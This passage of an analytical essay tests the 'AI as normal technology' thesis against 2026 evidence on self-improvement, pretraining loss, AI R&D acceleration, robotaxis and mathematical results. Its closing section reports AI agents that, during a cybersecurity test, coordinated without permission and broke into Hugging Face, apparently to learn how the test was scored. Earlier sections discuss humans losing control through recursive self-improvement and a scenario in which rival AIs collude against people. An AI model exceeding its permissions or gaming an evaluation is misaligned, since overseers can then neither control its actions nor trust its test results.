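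The strongest objection is that people might not have AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that if some AI systems turn against people, other systems will defend people. The AI Futures Project replies that if the defenders' AI also has the wrong goals, there is no defense. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United States and China each rely on AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal. The group concedes that a defense might be possible if only some systems had the wrong goals. So the argument about human power is sound as long as people have AI they can trust and keep the final say over how others use it, but it doesn't show that they will.

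### From "not new" to "unless and until"

Narayanan and Kapoor said more about self-improvement after the book, in the September 2025 guide. They admitted that their essay could have been much more explicit about it and explained that they saw the main disagreement elsewhere. They didn't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. They also thought that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. But in a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved it.

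The joint statement two months later set a clearer test of their view. It defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy such AI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only by learning from the real world, which takes time. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides agreed that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

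By July 2026 Narayanan was treating self-improvement as a real possibility. He told his audience that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. He asked them to suppose that a company achieves recursive self-improvement within the next year, and said he wasn't very worried about it.

The term "self-improving AI" covers a wide range of possibilities. At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design, and software tests them and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan calls this a glorified version of the automatic tuning that researchers have used for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of all AI researchers worldwide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses a definition between the two, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without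 human help. Anthropic thinks such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to make AI much faster and more efficient, because computers can easily check for those gains. He doesn't expect it to produce human creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. In terms of the model, *k* could be below 1 for some abilities and above 1 for others. He also distinguishes between self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and says that none of them implies any of the others. That is logically correct, but one could still be likely to cause another. An AI that could do all of AI research, for example, would be well placed to work on the abilities it lacked.

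In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first item on its research agenda is measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with checkable answers, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to test AI on long, messy research problems and hope to get early warning if they are wrong.

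Narayanan and Kapoor place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. They want to score high on both, and they criticize people who point out a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, they want to know how to make the trials faster. This is sensible, but it complicates their case for slow change, which relies on some of the bottlenecks they would like to remove. They can still consistently want faster drug trials and want to keep AI from controlling a power station, because speeding up the trials would not give AI that control.

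Most of these changes make the 2024 argument more exact. Narayanan and Kapoor now say which kinds of research they expect to be hard for AI, which obstacles lie outside the laboratory, and what would show that they were wrong. But the claim that self-improvement is nothing new has changed in substance. In the book, the long history of compilers and automated tools was a reason to expect no break. Now they say their framework holds "unless and until" self-improvement causes a break, so the framework can't also be evidence that it won't cause one. Their case now depends on open-ended research staying hard for AI, on slow learning from the real world, and on people keeping control of how they use the results.

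## What AI systems have shown since the book

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement that AI companies usually keep private. It is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI progress comes in jumps.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over the whole text. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect model would score zero. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage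 that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested by OpenAI on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits two connected straight lines to the models' loss. On this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The exact ratio depends on the fit, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

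The two lines meet, so the slope steepens without a jump. But nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. OpenAI made that gain over several models. If one model had made it in a single step, it would have been a discontinuity of about five years by AI Impacts' measure.

The old trend, an average drop of 0.022 a year, is also an unreliable baseline because it combines one quick drop with a long plateau. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that little changed after GPT-4 until GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

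A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers an ordinary explanation for the plateau and what followed in *gw's Shortform*. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could apply its saved-up ideas and spare computing power in quick succession. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true. If it is true, the slope should flatten when the backlog runs out. Anthropic's loss curve fits the explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never stopped falling.

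Part of the graph's shape may come from how it was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz says the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some progress during the plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

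Loss and capability can also improve at different rates. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in the trend of two capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, so scores can rise while loss barely changes. The faster fall in loss therefore does not show that AI as a whole has been improving seven times faster.

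The reported link between abilities and particular levels of loss is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. According to Huxiu's summary of Pachocki's post, transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below a loss of about 0.8, a steady run of pioneering results on open mathematical problems came at about 0.76, and another abrupt change may come between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. The pattern resembles Yudkowsky's reactor example, in which a small, smooth change in one quantity has sudden effects.

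### Anthropic's chart and Narayanan's answer

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed three ways for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. They cover how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. For the first, Anthropic published a chart of its own work by level of automation. Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of that work, the figure that made the headlines (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share at Level 5, the top of the scale, was 0%.

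Some people took the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. In a note on Substack later that month, Narayanan replied that they were conflating six different things: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. A researcher who gives Claude an experiment to run and then checks the result has delegated a task. If she can stop checking, Claude has automated the task, but she still has to decide which experiment comes next. A laboratory that also automated that decision might produce more papers but no better ideas.

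His first reason for doubting that delegation means faster progress is what happened to programming. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point, and neither has happened. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the drawbacks include worse code and burnout. METR's Thomas Kwa makes a related calculation in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive, a large gain but far short of eightfold.

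Narayanan's second reason is that individual scientists have been getting more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, been slowing down. He thinks AI makes this worse because researchers who consult similar models come to have similar ideas. He admits it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt the AI companies. The claim is hard to test, since he also says people can recognize real progress only in retrospect.

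The third reason is that some work never becomes a well-defined task. Narayanan expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify and to keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. Earlier in the year, Anthropic found that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. This supports Narayanan's view, though he didn't base his argument on such gaps because he thought AI might overcome them soon.

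In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence against him. As Mowshowitz summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. The assessors found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

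Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic already seems to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

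Whether the speedup will compound depends on what caused it. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had their own twofold speedup in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak to explain that speedup. Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an uneven pattern that fits this explanation. One of its four measures didn't accelerate, possibly because recent training has not focused on work under that measure's limits, which allow models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools.

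Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. The graph has too few models and too much redacted to show whether progress jumped, sped up or did both.

A new training method could double the pace of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could double it again. METR favors the second explanation in its assessment, and it saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't. That makes Narayanan's first two reasons look weaker than they did in September. Delegation has probably brought faster progress, at least on the tests that make up these indexes. The speedup came without full automation, as he and Kapoor would have predicted, but it also suggests that keeping people involved may not keep the pace slow.

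Narayanan wants people to remain a bottleneck because that keeps them in control. In his note, he says they needn't supervise every task if they step in at enough points and invest in understanding what the AI is doing. He thinks this balance "can break" under full recursive self-improvement, because a closed loop would leave no points for people to step in. He considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training, and he welcomed a statement by OpenAI that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. The ladder has no threshold of generality, but Narayanan now recognizes a point beyond which people could lose control. Competition pushes companies towards that point, because the more people slow the work down, the more a company gains by removing them from it.

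### Driving and mathematics

In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow progress because AI will have to gain tacit knowledge by acting in the world. Their example is the self-driving car, and they expand on it in a passage of their 2025 essay that the AI Futures Project quotes. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, and each better version produced better games to learn from. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, since better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. The process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for cars, because a company can't put a thousand times as many cars on the road until it knows that the last version was safe.

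Fortune (November 2026), in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", reported that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Carscoops (November 2026), in "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day", reported that one of the company's two recalls had no fix yet.

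Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind the kind of knowledge drivers use when police hold back traffic. Most drivers have never had a lesson on this, but they understand at once that they shouldn't drive around the police.

Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that people need very little practice to drive, and that some teenagers are passable after ten or twenty hours. Twenty hours at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles, and Waymo's cars had covered at least 450,000 times that distance before the freeway ban. Alexander sees no reason why future AI couldn't learn from data as efficiently as people, or more so. He applies the same argument to knowledge of society. ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, and a sufficiently efficient learner could learn a great deal from them.

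He is right that two decades is not a fixed minimum. But most of Waymo's miles were ordinary service rather than practice, and they also provided evidence that the cars were safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. Even a fleet that learned faster would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe.

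A mathematical proof needs no real-world testing, and a computer can check it line by line. A December 2026 analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, "Quantifying the mathocalypse", counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four. The wave included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Huxiu reports that the proof, by a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, ran to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

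By AI Impacts' measure, this is a discontinuity of more than thirty years in mathematical results, even though pretraining loss only changed slope. This discontinuity is the best evidence so far that gradual improvement in AI methods can have abrupt effects. The pace may not last, because AI companies had good reason to try famous problems first and the remaining ones may be harder.

AI's results in mathematics also count against part of what Narayanan said in July. He told his audience that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow domains. AI has since solved a third of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which is hard to call a narrow exception. Counterexamples made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with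 a quarter of human results in the past decade, so AI was not mainly searching for them. But Narayanan also said that AI improves fastest where computers can check the answers, and the contrast between mathematics and driving supports that claim.

### Accuracy and reliability

Most work is harder to check than a proof, and people who use AI for it complain mainly about reliability. In his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan presented his team's attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The team grouped ten to twelve measures under four headings. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same task right every time, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings. Calibration is whether it can tell if it has succeeded. Operational safety is whether people can recover from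 its mistakes, which may be impossible if it has deleted a company's database.

Accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't measure consistency. Suppose the water company's agent handles 70% of complaints correctly. If it always fails on handwritten letters and always succeeds on typed ones, the company can give it the typed ones and let clerks do the rest. If it fails on a random 30%, the clerks have to check everything. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished these two cases.

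The team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An overall reliability score depends on which measures it includes and how they are weighted, so the exact gap matters less than the fact that reliability improved less than accuracy. This gap helps explain how AI can do so well on tests and still need supervision at work. Waymo's cars can operate without a driver partly because they do only one job.

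Internal figures from AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time in OpenAI's and Google's internal work with the length that forecasters infer from benchmarks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Performance on real work is still improving quickly. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in March 2026, and 46% in October. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the agents still did not complete more than half of these tasks without help, but the success rate had doubled in seven months.

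### Agents that broke the rules

Besides making mistakes, some agents in 2026 did things their developers had not allowed. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had coordinated without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently with the main aim of learning how the test was scored.

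MIRI has long argued that an AI pursuing a goal will work around whatever is in its way, and this accident is a real example from systems well short of superintelligence. It also counts against expecting AI to stay under control simply because progress is gradual. Companies can learn from such accidents before they build stronger systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but only if they change how they test and supervise their agents.

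The break-in doesn't show that AI acting alone can outmatch people assisted by AI, because an intruder needs only one weakness that the defenders have overlooked. It didn't test whether the agents could stay in control after being discovered, against people who had equally capable AI and could switch off the computers the agents ran on. Still, OpenAI failed to prevent the break-in even though it had the same AI as its agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders get the same tools as attackers is therefore reassuring only where defenders use those tools and watch the right systems.
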